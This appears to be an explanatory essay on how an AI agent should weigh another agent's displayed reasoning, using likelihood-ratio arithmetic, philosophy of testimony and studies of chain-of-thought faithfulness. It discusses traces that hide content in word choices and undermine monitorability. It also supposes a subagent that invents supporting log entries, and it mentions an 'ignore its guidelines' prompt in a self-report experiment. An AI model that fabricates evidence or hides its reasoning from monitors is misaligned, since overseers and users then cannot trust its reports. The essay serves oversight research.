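# Should an AI agent treat another agent's displayed reasoning as evidence or as rhetoric?

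## What displayed reasoning is and what it means to weigh it

Displayed reasoning is any text that an AI agent shows as the reasoning behind its answer. Many current language models reason in writing before they answer. They restate the question, try an approach, check intermediate results and abandon what fails, and some version of that text may then appear beside the answer. A model can also write its justification afterwards. In both cases, the agent that shows the reasoning is the sender, and the receiver is the person or model that reads it and must decide how far it should change their confidence in the answer.

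Receivers often cannot redo the sender's work. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, start from the observation that nobody can master every subject, so people depend on what others tell them. AI agents increasingly occupy a place in that chain, and some of them pass on what further agents have told them. The receivers of displayed reasoning include:

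- a user, who wants to know whether to rely on an answer;
- a coordinating agent, which hands parts of a job to other AI agents (its subagents) and acts on their reports;
- a model that grades another model's work;
- a monitor, meaning a person or model that watches an AI system for harmful behaviour;
- a debate judge, who hears two agents argue against each other and gives a verdict.

### Traces, summaries and explanations

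A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the raw intermediate text that a model generates before its answer. A reasoning summary is a shortened or rewritten version of the trace that the receiver sees instead. A post-hoc explanation is a justification that a model writes after the answer is fixed. All three can look like a series of plausible steps ending in an answer, but some are further removed from the model's computation than others. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) order what an observer might examine into four tiers: the internal computation, the raw trace, the processed trace, and the explanation that a user reads.

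Even the raw trace is an output of the network, not a recording of its computation. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes several ways a trace can lack faithfulness, the property of reflecting the computation that produced the answer. The model may have settled on the answer before it wrote the reasons. It may need the extra computing steps that writing provides, while the words describe something else. It may also encode content in word choices that a reader would not notice. Experiments have found such gaps, and the newest models may widen them. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could complete many more tasks without any chain of thought, and that its traces had become substantially harder to monitor. Google DeepMind also called its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though it still judged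 the traces legible and informative.

Most receivers never see a raw trace from a leading closed model. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, the visible text of Claude's reasoning is always a summary written by a different model. On newer Claude models, even the summary stays hidden unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and returns a summary only on request, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar default. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that ordinary users of these companies' products also get summaries.

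Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek R1 or Qwen3, can read its raw traces. For closed models, usually only the developers can, though several companies gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, raw chains of thought for a pilot risk assessment. Davies and Bearman say developers keep traces private because rivals could train their own models on them and because traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

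Li and colleagues warn that a provider's summary of a trace may drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction. Readers would use those passages to judge how sure the model was. A summary may also add coherence that the trace lacked or claims it did not support. Li and colleagues did not test any of this, and the evidence from elsewhere is indirect. In *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), 62.5% of model-written summaries of a dialogue turned unresolved ambiguity into apparent certainty, but the study did not cover summaries of reasoning traces.

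In *SELFDOUBT*, Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) counted hedging expressions such as "maybe" and "not sure" in the displayed reasoning of seven models. They found no hedges in 17.7% of the raw traces and 35.4% of the provider summaries. This would be consistent with summarising removing expressions of doubt, but the summaries came from Claude, Grok and Gemini models and the raw traces from Qwen and GPT-OSS models, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the models. The share of summaries without hedges also varied widely, from under 1% for Gemini to about half for Claude and Grok.

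Summaries can also help readers, since raw traces can be hard to follow. When OpenAI published excerpts of its agents' traces from one case of misbehaviour, it put plain-language interpretations next to them.

A post-hoc explanation can be entirely unrelated to the process that produced the answer. Its writer can aim for clarity, persuasion or compliance with a company's policies, and need not be the model that found the answer. In their user study, Palod and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 write explanations for answers that DeepSeek R1 had produced. Such an explanation can be correct and useful, but it gives the receiver little reason to think that the stated grounds played any part in producing the answer.

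### The likelihood ratio

Suppose a program files some orders under the wrong date. A coordinating agent asks a subagent to find the cause. The subagent reports that a time-zone error is the cause, gives twelve steps of reasoning from the symptom to one line of code, and proposes a fix. The coordinator must decide whether to apply it.

The coordinator has less evidence than the twelve steps might suggest. In Anthropic's toolkit for building such systems, the subagent's intermediate tool calls and their results stay inside the subagent, and only its final message reaches the coordinator. The subagent therefore wrote the twelve steps after it had its diagnosis, which makes them a post-hoc explanation even if every step is true. The toolkit stores the subagent's transcript in a separate file, but the coordinator does not receive it by default. The coordinator may also condense the report further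 before a user reads it.

How much should the twelve steps count? Probability theory gives a rule. The odds that an answer is right are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, and a new observation changes them by multiplication:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{answer right})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{answer wrong})}$$

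The fraction is the likelihood ratio. The observation supports the answer if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and should not change confidence in it if the ratio is exactly 1.

Suppose this subagent's diagnoses have been right 60% of the time, so the prior odds are 1.5 to 1. Suppose also that a wrong fix does four times as much harm as a right fix does good. The coordinator should then apply the fix only if the odds that the diagnosis is right exceed 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Raising the odds from 1.5 to 4 takes an observation with a likelihood ratio of at least about 2.7.

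Now suppose the subagent produces twelve fluent steps for 95% of its right diagnoses and 95% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio of "twelve fluent steps" is then 1, so the odds that a diagnosis is right should stay at 1.5 to 1. But suppose the coordinator responds to fluency, applying half of all proposed fixes when it sees only the diagnosis and 90% when it also sees the steps. Over 100 reports, of which 60 are right, the steps raise the number of right fixes it applies from 30 to 54 and the number of wrong ones from 20 to 36. Either way, 40% of the fixes it applies are wrong. If a wrong fix does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the coordinator ends up considerably worse off for having read the reasoning.

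Reasoning of this sort makes the receiver more likely to accept the answer but doesn't help the receiver tell right answers from wrong ones. Palod and colleagues described the effect of reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations on the people in their study as "persuasive but not informative". *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, makes the related methodological point that nobody should assume the mere presence of a trace provides evidential support.

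The number of steps can also mislead, because the steps are rarely separate pieces of evidence. Once the subagent has settled on a time-zone error, it will probably write steps two to twelve to fit, whether or not the diagnosis is right. A receiver who treats each of the twelve steps as separate evidence, with a modest likelihood ratio of 1.2, will multiply the odds by almost 9 by counting the same evidence many times.

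Displayed reasoning can also be informative, and the hedging counts in *SELFDOUBT* supply a real case. The seven models gave 5,455 answers to multiple-choice questions, and about 80.5% of the answers were right, which is odds of 4.1 to 1. In 1,384 cases the displayed reasoning contained no hedge, and 1,330 of those answers were right: 96.1%, or odds of 24.6 to 1. The likelihood ratio of "no hedges" is therefore about 6. Put another way, roughly 30% of right answers came without a hedge, and only 5% of wrong ones did. The presence of a hedge was weaker evidence in the other direction, with a ratio of about 0.7, and hedged answers were still right three times out of four. (Pandey and colleagues re-examined the 54 apparent errors among the unhedged answers and found only 8 of them genuine. They did not do the same for the hedged answers, so the raw counts give the fairer comparison.)

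A coordinator should not apply that 6 to the time-zone report, because the figure pools seven models and three sets of questions. Strong models answering easy questions probably hedge less and make fewer errors, so a receiver that already knew which model had answered and how hard the question was would learn less from the missing hedges. The signal also depends entirely on wording. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt or a model that suppresses hedging could distort it, but they did not test for this.

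A likelihood ratio applies to a particular observation, and two receivers can observe different things in the same text if only one of them can recognise a fault that should count against it. Li and colleagues asked a model to look for security flaws in code. In one case, it argued that null characters inside a piece of text would make the program reserve too little memory for that text. The argument fails because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. Human reviewers saw this and rejected the analysis. A jury of three language models unanimously accepted it, even though they had the code, the trace and the reference answer.

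### Four views of the same report

People who disagree about displayed reasoning mostly disagree about where its information comes from, if it has any. If the subagent's report is testimony, a statement believed on the speaker's word, the coordinator should trust the diagnosis as far as the subagent's reliability and motives warrant. If it is argument, the coordinator should check for itself whether the twelve steps establish a time-zone error. If it is rhetoric, chosen for its effect on the audience whether or not the conclusion is true, the coordinator should discount whatever the subagent could have written just as easily for a wrong diagnosis. If it is a by-product of computation, the coordinator should read it for signs of how the subagent reached its diagnosis, including signs that aren't part of its argument.

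Whether such a report is evidence or rhetoric is a matter of degree, because text chosen to persuade can still carry information. Suppose the subagent will defend any diagnosis it reaches and will quote a supporting log entry if it finds one. It finds an entry that is off by exactly the difference between the server's time and standard time in 60% of the cases where the diagnosis is right and 15% of the cases where it is wrong. Quoting that entry then has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the odds that the diagnosis is right from 1.5:1 to 6:1, which is enough to apply the fix. A report without such an entry has a ratio of about 0.5 and lowers the odds to 0.7:1, however persuasive the rest of the report is. These figures assume that the subagent quotes only entries that exist. If it sometimes invents them, the 15% rises towards 60% and the ratio falls towards 1.

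## Treating displayed reasoning as testimony: weigh the speaker

The log entry in the subagent's report had a likelihood ratio of 4 because the subagent quoted only entries that exist. The coordinator has not seen the log, so it cannot tell whether the entry is real. If the subagent invents a supporting entry in 20% of the cases where it finds none, it quotes an entry for 68% of its right diagnoses and 32% of its wrong ones. The ratio drops to about 2.1, and the quotation raises the odds that the diagnosis is right from 1.5:1 to only 3.2:1, below the 4:1 that the coordinator needs before it applies the fix. Any invention rate above about 11% leaves the odds below 4:1, and the coordinator can learn the rate only from the subagent's past conduct.

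For most of what they know, people have to judge the speaker in this way, because someone who lacks the knowledge to find an answer often lacks the knowledge to check the steps towards it. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, make this argument for AI agents. An agent that must judge a single response on a subject it doesn't know well falls back on how plausible the response sounds, and a confident fabrication can then beat a terse correct answer. The agent will often find it easier to assess how reliable the sender has been. (Even a receiver that does check an argument usually takes some premises on trust.)

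On this view, the twelve steps in the subagent's report are twelve more statements by the same speaker. Each deserves about as much trust as the subagent's other statements of that kind.

### Earned trust and default trust

David Hume held that trust in testimony must rest on experience of its reliability. The modern form of this view is reductionism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists require a hearer to have positive reasons for thinking the speaker reliable, and those reasons cannot ultimately rest on testimony. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, held that a hearer may believe what people say unless there is reason for doubt. He argued that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that they naturally have some sense of whom not to trust.

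Both positions have well-known difficulties. Nobody has time to confirm enough testimony to show that it is generally reliable, and checking one witness often means relying on another. But default trust seems to permit gullibility. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook containing a report, in what looks like English, that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the report, but would be irrational to believe it.

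Hume's position suits AI agents better than Reid's does. A language model doesn't share the human nature that Reid appealed to, and developers have to measure how far training has disposed it to tell the truth. This is easier to measure in a model than in a person, because a developer can give a model thousands of problems with known answers.

Elizabeth Fricker, a present-day philosopher in Hume's tradition, thinks it is a mistake to ask how reliable testimony is in general. People report their own taste in music very reliably but are less reliable on politics. Fricker asks for reasons to trust this speaker, on this subject, on this occasion, and expects the hearer to monitor the speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence. A coordinator that followed this advice would give a model's record with date errors more weight than its average score across many subjects. If a subagent had no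 record, the coordinator could start from the records of other subagents with the same underlying model, tools and instructions.

The demand for monitoring is harder to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers cite evidence from social psychology that people are bad at detecting false testimony, though others read the evidence differently. Tone is an even less reliable cue with a language model, because training can change it without changing accuracy. Cues can still work when someone has checked them against answers known to be right or wrong, as Pandey and colleagues did for missing hedges. A listener's impression that a speaker sounds sure has not been checked in this way.

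### Assurance and evidence

On Hume's view, a statement is much like an instrument reading, and the hearer estimates its reliability. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), the philosopher Richard Moran argues that this view misses what a speaker does in telling somebody something. The speaker takes responsibility for the truth of the statement, which gives the hearer a different kind of reason to believe it.

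Petroff's *Understanding that We're Getting Told* describes how Moran illustrates the difference with Antonioni's film *Blow-Up*. A photographer takes pictures of a couple in a park and later notices what appears to be a corpse in one of them. The photograph is evidence of the death whatever the photographer believed or intended. Moran thinks telling is like a sketch the photographer might have drawn instead, because a friend looking at the sketch would have to rely on the photographer's beliefs and intentions.

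Moran also compares statements to planted evidence. A detective who learns that someone left a footprint on purpose, to lead people to a conclusion, stops treating it as good evidence. Speakers always make their statements on purpose, so if a statement were merely evidence of what the speaker believes, Moran argues, its deliberateness should discredit it in the same way. It normally doesn't, and Moran thinks this is because the speaker has openly vouched for the statement and given the hearer a right to complain if it is false.

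Peter Graham, reviewing Moran's later book *The Exchange of Words* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, rejects the argument from planted evidence. The value of deliberately produced evidence depends on why someone produced it. A guide who leaves footprints across a snowfield to mark the safe route has planted them, and walkers are right to follow them. Lackey raises a different problem. Suppose a friend tells you that a shop is open, and an eavesdropper with the same background knowledge overhears. The friend has assured only you, yet your belief seems no better founded than the eavesdropper's.

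Graham thinks Moran can accept this verdict, because bystanders can also draw conclusions from a known penalty. Only the police can fine speeding drivers, but the threat of a fine gives other drivers a reason to expect that most cars will stay near the limit. If assurance works this way, it raises confidence by making false statements rarer, and a likelihood ratio already captures that. Schmitt argues in *The Assurance View of Testimony* that a promise made irresponsibly still binds the person who made it, whereas an irresponsible speaker's assurance gives the hearer no good reason to believe what they say. Moran himself grants that the quality of the reason an assurance gives depends on the speaker's sincerity and proper care.

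Displayed reasoning written for a reader, such as the subagent's final message, resembles the sketch. But the subagent has little obvious stake in being right. It may stop running when the job ends, and any complaint would go to its developer or operator. Rodney's blog essay *Testimony Without a Testifier* calls this an accountability gap: a human expert who misdiagnoses a bug has to answer for it, but nobody asserted the model's particular diagnosis. The gap may be narrower than this, because developers can penalise wrong answers in training and operators can replace an unreliable model. Where these penalties work, the model's record improves. If the subagent also vouches for its diagnosis, that adds evidence beyond the record only if it vouches less often for wrong diagnoses than for right ones.

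### Whether a language model can testify

On a traditional account of testimony, a speaker knows something and passes that knowledge on, which seems to rule out a speaker with no beliefs. Lackey argues that hearers learn from a speaker's words and that the speaker's beliefs can be irrelevant. In one of her cases, a creationist teacher gives an accurate lesson on human evolution from textbooks she has read but doesn't believe, and her pupils learn the facts. Rodney retells another case, in which a brain injury has left a woman named Bertha with unreliable beliefs about the animals she sees but reliable statements about them. When she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse but says she saw a deer. Her neighbour Henry has good evidence that her reports are accurate, and according to Lackey he can learn from her that there was a deer on the trail.

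If Lackey is right, a receiver can use a model's statements without settling whether the model has beliefs or what they are, but the statements have to vary with the facts. They don't in Lackey's case of Jill, which is also in Rodney's essay. Jill saw an orca while boating and says so. But she is starting a whale-watching business and would have reported an orca whether or not she had seen one, so her report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the person she tells doesn't gain knowledge.

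Rodney suspects that language models are like Jill because they sound equally confident whether or not they are right, but this confuses a statement's tone with its content. A subagent that blamed every bug on time zones would be like Jill. If a subagent instead names many different causes and is right 60% of the time, its statements depend on the facts to a useful degree, even if it sounds equally confident when it is wrong.

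Other philosophers ask for more than dependence on the facts. Edward Craig distinguishes a good informant from a mere source of information, and Miranda Fricker (not the Elizabeth Fricker discussed earlier) develops the distinction in *Group Testimony?*. A friend who comes home from a match with a sunburnt nose is a source of information about the weather, and so is a friend you overhear muttering about forgotten sun cream. A friend who answers your question about the weather is an informant, and has taken on your need to know as a shared purpose. Miranda Fricker connects this with Annette Baier's distinction between trust and reliance. Kant's neighbours relied on his walks to set their clocks. If he had overslept, they could have been disappointed but not betrayed, because he had never told them the time.

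A monitor that reads a raw trace written for no reader is overhearing the agent, whereas a user who asks for an explanation is asking for testimony. The raw trace can be better evidence because the agent isn't adjusting it for an audience.

Whether the user is really being told anything is still disputed. In the master's thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) writes that most accounts of testimony require the speaker to have an intention to communicate, a mental state that current AI systems probably lack. Some philosophers therefore propose new categories, such as Ori Freiman's "AI-testimony". Bell prefers to keep the concept as it is and reason about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, wherever the two are alike in the ways that matter to the question. Petruzella (2025) points out in *The Inconsistency Critique* that users already treat chatbots as informants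 by arguing with them, accepting their corrections and getting annoyed when they are evasive.

Usage of that kind shows how people behave, but not whether they are justified. Calling displayed reasoning "testimony" does not by itself change any likelihood ratio. Bell's proposal is more useful to a receiver because it prompts the receiver to ask which habits of trust carry over. Comparing a speaker's past statements with the facts carries over easily, but asking whether the speaker would be ashamed to be caught lying may not carry over at all.

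### What a trace can attest

A trace can contain statements about the world, such as "The log entry is two hours off," and statements about how the sender reached its answer, such as "I compared the log with the server clock and ruled out a caching fault." A good record on the first kind doesn't show that the sender is reliable on the second, just as a doctor who makes excellent diagnoses may be wrong about which symptom prompted them. Statements about the process are also harder to check, because an answer key lists the right answers but not how a model found them.

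Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, proposes two conditions that a machine's report about itself must meet to count as evidence for what it reports:

- **Reference:** the "I" in the report must pick out the system that produced the report.
- **Causation:** the state that the report describes must have played a part in producing the report.

A recording of someone saying that it is raining fails the causation condition. The words may happen to be true, but today's weather did not help produce them. The natural test is whether the report would have been different if the state had been different and the prompt the same.

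Šekrst applied the conditions to statements that two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, generate about their own consciousness. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in Pythia's training data, which contains 383 billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text). It occurs about 2,664 times per billion tokens in the example dialogues used to turn OLMo 2 into an assistant. When Šekrst asked the finished OLMo 2 model whether it was conscious, the answer was no in 23 of 25 samples. When the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, the answer was yes in 19 of 25. Šekrst concludes that neither the denials nor the affirmations are evidence about consciousness, because the wording came from curated training text and the answer changed with the framing of the question.

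These experiments did not cover reasoning traces, but the two conditions apply to them too. Palod and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 explain answers that DeepSeek R1 had produced. If V3 had used "I" to describe R1's reasoning, it would have failed the reference condition. A provider's summary has a similar problem if one model writes in the first person about what another did, because even an accurate summary is then hearsay. The subagent in the running example does better, since the same model did the work and wrote the report.

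Causation is harder to establish. Diagnostic reports often say that the writer ruled out other causes, so a model may say this whether or not it considered any. In several experiments, reasoning traces omitted a cause that had changed the answer. The transcript gives the coordinator an independent record of outward actions, such as whether the subagent queried the server clock. To check inward steps, the coordinator would need an experiment that changes the model's internal state without changing the prompt, then tests whether the report changes to match. Šekrst cites a 2025 experiment of this kind, in which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the internal representation of a known concept into Claude models. The most capable models reported the concept about 20% of the time under favourable conditions and almost never reported one that wasn't there. At those rates, a positive report is strong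 evidence that a concept was inserted, while silence is very weak evidence that none was. But an account of how a model found a bug is much longer and more complicated than a report of an inserted concept.

Šekrst also requires that a report stay the same when the framing changes. A coordinator can easily test this by asking the subagent how it found the fault, then asking again in a way that presupposes a different method. If the subagent goes along with the different method, its account depends on how the question is worded. A stable account proves less, since training can produce stability too. None of this affects the subagent's statements about the world, such as the quoted log entry.

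### Learning whom to trust from a history

Zhou and colleagues turned the testimony view into a procedure for AI agents. An agent receives a question, its peers' answers to it, and a history of their answers to earlier questions (five in the main experiments). It then gives its own answer.

Zhou and colleagues first tested whether models use their peers' history at all. They gave small models two peers, one always right and one always wrong, and rewarded the models during training for correct final answers. With the peers' reasoning visible, Qwen 2.5-3B reached 86.5% on a set of mathematics problems. The researchers then swapped the peers' roles for the final question only, so that the peer with the perfect history was wrong. An agent that trusted the history should have done much worse, but accuracy fell only to 81.1%, and on a set of coding problems it rose slightly. The model chose between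 the current answers on their apparent merits and largely ignored who had given them. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy on the mathematics problems fell to 48.7%.

Their remedy, Epistemic Context Learning, splits the task into two stages. In the first, the agent sees only the history and writes a profile of each peer's reliability. In the second, it sees the profiles, the new question and the new answers, but not the raw history. Withholding the new question from the first stage stops the agent from judging its peers by how convincing they sound now. Zhou and colleagues also rewarded the model in training for naming the most reliable peer at the end of the first stage. With both the split and the reward, Qwen 2.5-3B reached 100% on the mathematics and coding problems. The same reward without the split made the model worse, because it learned to guess the reliable peer from the current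 answers.

Larger models used the two-stage method without extra training. In the hardest setting, each model had four peers. One always gave the right answer with a justification, and the other three gave wrong answers supported by reasoning with small, deliberately inserted errors. The table shows accuracy on two difficult question sets, MMLU-Pro (many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

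| Model | MMLU-Pro: alone | Peers' reasoning, no history | Two-stage method | GPQA: alone | Peers' reasoning, no history | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-30B | 75.6% | 81.1% | 92.2% | 72.5% | 65.0% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 91.1% | 77.5% | 80.0% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 90.0% | 82.5% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.4% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
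| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 87.8% | 98.9% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.8% | 87.8% | 98.9% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |

The two-stage method beat aggregation without history in all twelve comparisons. On GPQA, three of the six models did worse with their peers' reasoning than alone, and information about the peers more than made up the loss. However, the test sets were small. GPQA had 40 test questions, so each question was worth 2.5 percentage points. The setting also favours the method, because one peer is always right and a model only has to identify that peer to answer correctly.

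In a more natural setting, the peers were one strong model and three weak ones, all trying to answer correctly. With reasoning visible, the method helped these six models in eight of twelve comparisons, by one to five points, tied in three and hurt in one. A coordinator with honest subagents of unequal ability could probably expect results closer to these.

### When the record comes from easier tasks

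In these experiments, the history and the test questions came from the same datasets. Real coordinators often have a record of routine jobs but must decide about an unusual one. The trust that the method creates can also do harm. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the peers' roles, the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash using the two-stage method fell by more than 40%. They warn that agents may rely too much on a peer that has been reliable and then fails or becomes compromised.

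A short record is limited evidence even about performance on similar tasks. A peer that is right 90% of the time has a 59% chance of answering five questions in a row correctly, and one that is right 60% of the time has about an 8% chance. Five successes therefore favour the better peer by a ratio of about 7.6, which helps in choosing between the two. The ratio may be worthless if the next task is a kind that both peers do badly.

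The obvious fix is to keep separate records for different kinds of task, which requires some idea of which tasks are alike. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, suggests looking at how errors get corrected. A mistake can change a model's output if the model can run its code and read the error message, but not if it only writes plausible code, even if that code is sometimes right. A subagent with a good record on bugs it could reproduce should therefore do well on other reproducible bugs, but its record is much weaker evidence of how it will handle a fault that appears only on a customer's machine. This is a hypothesis about which records will transfer, and Reynolds sets out tests that could refute it.

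For the time-zone report, the choice of record can decide whether the coordinator should apply the fix. Suppose the subagent's 60% comes from 100 past diagnoses: 80 of reproducible bugs, of which 52 were right, and 20 of bugs it could not reproduce, of which 8 were right. Suppose also that it never invents log entries, so the quoted entry keeps its likelihood ratio of 4 for both kinds of bug. If the wrong dates are reproducible, the odds that the diagnosis is right are 7.4:1 and the coordinator should apply the fix, but if they aren't, the odds are only 2.7:1 and it should not. With the pooled record, the odds would be 6:1 in both cases, and the coordinator would apply the fix in both.

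Splitting the record leaves fewer cases in each part. Eight successes in 20 are compatible with a true success rate from about 22% to 61%, and at the top of that range the coordinator should apply the fix after all. It could wait for more diagnoses of this kind, but opening the log would settle this one faster.

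## Treating displayed reasoning as argument: check the steps

A coordinator that opens the log no longer has to estimate how often the subagent invents entries. It can also read the line of code that the report blames and check the steps that connect the two. Treating displayed reasoning as argument aims to base the coordinator's confidence on the log, the code and the steps, so that if everything holds up, the subagent's track record adds little.

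Checking the steps is most attractive when the sender has no relevant track record, because a sound argument is just as good from an agent that has never handled a similar bug. It also lets a receiver use good work from an unknown sender and catch mistakes by one that is usually right.

### Argument and authority

The best-known case for this view is Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). In its example, a famous geologist and a delinquent teenager make equally surprising claims about rocks. A listener who hears only the claims might give the geologist's a 90% chance of being true and the teenager's 10%. If both then give full technical arguments that are equally good, with references that check out, a listener who can follow the arguments should give the geologist at most a small advantage. But if one speaker argues well and the other badly, the listener should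 still favor the better argument after learning that the speakers have the same credentials.

Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry with a pavement and a sprinkler. The pavement is slippery 90% of the time when the sprinkler is on, and the sprinkler is on for 10% of the night. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance that the pavement is slippery at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, whether or not they also know that it is night, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

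Arguments and experts form a similar chain. True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and good arguments tend to convince experts. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist, but a listener who already has the arguments doesn't need the sign:

$$P(\text{truth} \mid \text{argument, expert}) = P(\text{truth} \mid \text{argument})$$

In other words, once the listener has the argument, the expert's endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1. If this held exactly for the time-zone report, the coordinator could ignore whether its best or worst subagent wrote the twelve steps.

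### Where the sender still matters

Yudkowsky grants that nobody can completely eliminate reliance on authority. One reason is that a receiver can't always check the premises. Catarina Dutilh Novaes, in *The Role of Trust in Argumentation* (2020), treats "A, therefore B" as three assertions: A, B, and that A supports B. A coordinator might confirm that a two-hour discrepancy in the log would support the diagnosis but still have only the subagent's word that the discrepancy exists. The equation doesn't apply in that case because the coordinator has only a report of the evidence.

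Botting (2018), in *Two Types of Argument from Position to Know*, agrees that when an expert supplies the evidence for a claim, it is the evidence that supports the claim, and the expert only provides access to it. Botting suggests that a novice who can't evaluate the evidence needs only a justified belief that the expert has some. That may be reasonable, but the novice is then relying on the expert's testimony again.

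The sender may also have left something out. A two-hour clock error can change an order's date only if the order arrived within two hours of midnight. If some of the misdated orders arrived at noon, a time-zone error can't be the whole explanation, even if all twelve steps are true. The coordinator can't discover this by checking the steps if the report never mentions the order times. Yudkowsky accepts this limit, since a good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence. In a comment on the post, Robin Hanson objects that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. The subagent's report also omits, by design, the tool calls and results that led to the diagnosis. A sender that wants to persuade can also leave things out deliberately.

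Finally, the receiver can make mistakes. Yudkowsky assumes a listener who knows enough to follow the technical case, and says that otherwise the arguments are "just impressive noises". Receivers can't always tell whether they know enough. In 2024, a commenter on the post observed that popular cranks benefit from audiences who wrongly believe they can follow the technical arguments. Models can miss faults too, like the jury that accepted the bad argument about null characters.

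### The arithmetic of checking

Call an argument sound if it establishes its conclusion and flawed if it doesn't, whether because of a false premise, a bad step or an omission. Suppose a reader rejects a flawed argument with probability *d* and wrongly rejects a sound one with probability *f*. When an argument passes this reader's check, the likelihood ratio in favour of its being sound is

$$\frac{P(\text{passes} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{passes} \mid \text{flawed})} = \frac{1-f}{1-d}$$

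The table applies this to five readers. The last two columns use the coordinator's numbers: the subagent is right 60% of the time, and the coordinator applies a fix only if the odds exceed 4:1. For now, these columns are based on the assumption that right diagnoses always come with sound arguments and wrong ones with flawed arguments.

| Rejects flawed arguments (*d*) | Rejects sound arguments (*f*) | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability sound, from even odds | Odds for the diagnosis, from 1.5:1 | Apply the fix? |
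|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 10 | 91% | 15:1 | Yes |
| 90% | 20% | 8 | 89% | 12:1 | Yes |
| 50% | 0% | 2 | 67% | 3:1 | No |
| 20% | 0% | 1.25 | 56% | 1.9:1 | No |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% | 1.5:1 | No |

The same twelve steps can therefore be strong evidence for one reader and almost none for another. A coordinator that never rejects a sound argument must catch at least 62.5% of flawed ones to reach 4:1. General suspicion doesn't help. The reader in the last row rejects nine in ten arguments, whether sound or flawed, so a pass is no evidence that an argument is sound.

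Right diagnoses can also come with bad arguments. If 30% of the subagent's right diagnoses have bad arguments, the best reader in the table passes 73% of right diagnoses and 10% of wrong ones, so the ratio for a pass falls from 10 to 7.3. That reader rejects 27% of right diagnoses and 90% of wrong ones, so the ratio for a rejection is 0.3, which is good evidence against the diagnosis but far from a refutation.

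A reader's *d* also depends on the sender. A reader might catch nine in ten of a weak model's errors but only two in ten of a strong model's, because the strong model's remaining errors are subtler. So although checking was supposed to make knowledge of the sender unnecessary, the reader still needs some to judge how much to trust an argument that passes.

Extra readers help only if they miss different things. Suppose three readers each catch half of all flawed arguments and never reject a sound one. If their mistakes are independent, a flawed argument gets past all three one time in eight, so a sound argument is eight times as likely to pass. If they all miss the same flaws, a sound argument is only twice as likely to pass, the same as with one reader. Three copies of one model are probably closer to the second case.

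### Combining content and source

Since receivers usually check some things and take others on trust, they need a way to combine the two. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, do this with a single application of probability theory. A report of evidence depends both on whether the hypothesis H is true and on whether the source is reliable:

$$P(\text{report} \mid H) = P(\text{report} \mid H, \text{reliable})\,P(\text{reliable}) + P(\text{report} \mid H, \text{unreliable})\,P(\text{unreliable})$$

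The receiver calculates the same quantity for the case where H is false and divides one by the other to get an ordinary likelihood ratio. Content and source interact in this ratio, so the effect of a good source depends on the argument's content.

There is therefore a limit to how much evidence from a partly reliable source can change belief. Suppose the source has a 60% chance of being reliable, and that an unreliable source reports the evidence half the time, whether or not it exists. Suppose also that the evidence exists in 99% of cases where the hypothesis is true and 10% of cases where it is false. The evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9.9 if the receiver sees it directly, but only about 3.1 if this source reports it. Evidence ten times stronger, with a ratio of 99, would raise the report's ratio only to 3.9. The report's ratio can never exceed 4, so a receiver who starts at even odds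 can't become more than 80% confident from this source's report.

This is compatible with Yudkowsky's equation, because the ceiling applies only to evidence that the receiver has heard about but can't inspect. A coordinator can gain more by verifying one important premise than by reading any number of further steps that rest on the subagent's word.

Hahn and colleagues also tested whether people combine content and source in this way. They asked 97 sixth-form students to rate how convinced someone should be by short arguments, for example that a drug is safe because studies found no side effects. The argument cited one study or fifty, and the speaker had read about them in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. Strong evidence and a reliable source each raised the ratings, and together they raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects, as the model predicts. The source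 made more difference than the number of studies, which seems reasonable because nobody in the scenario could look at the studies.

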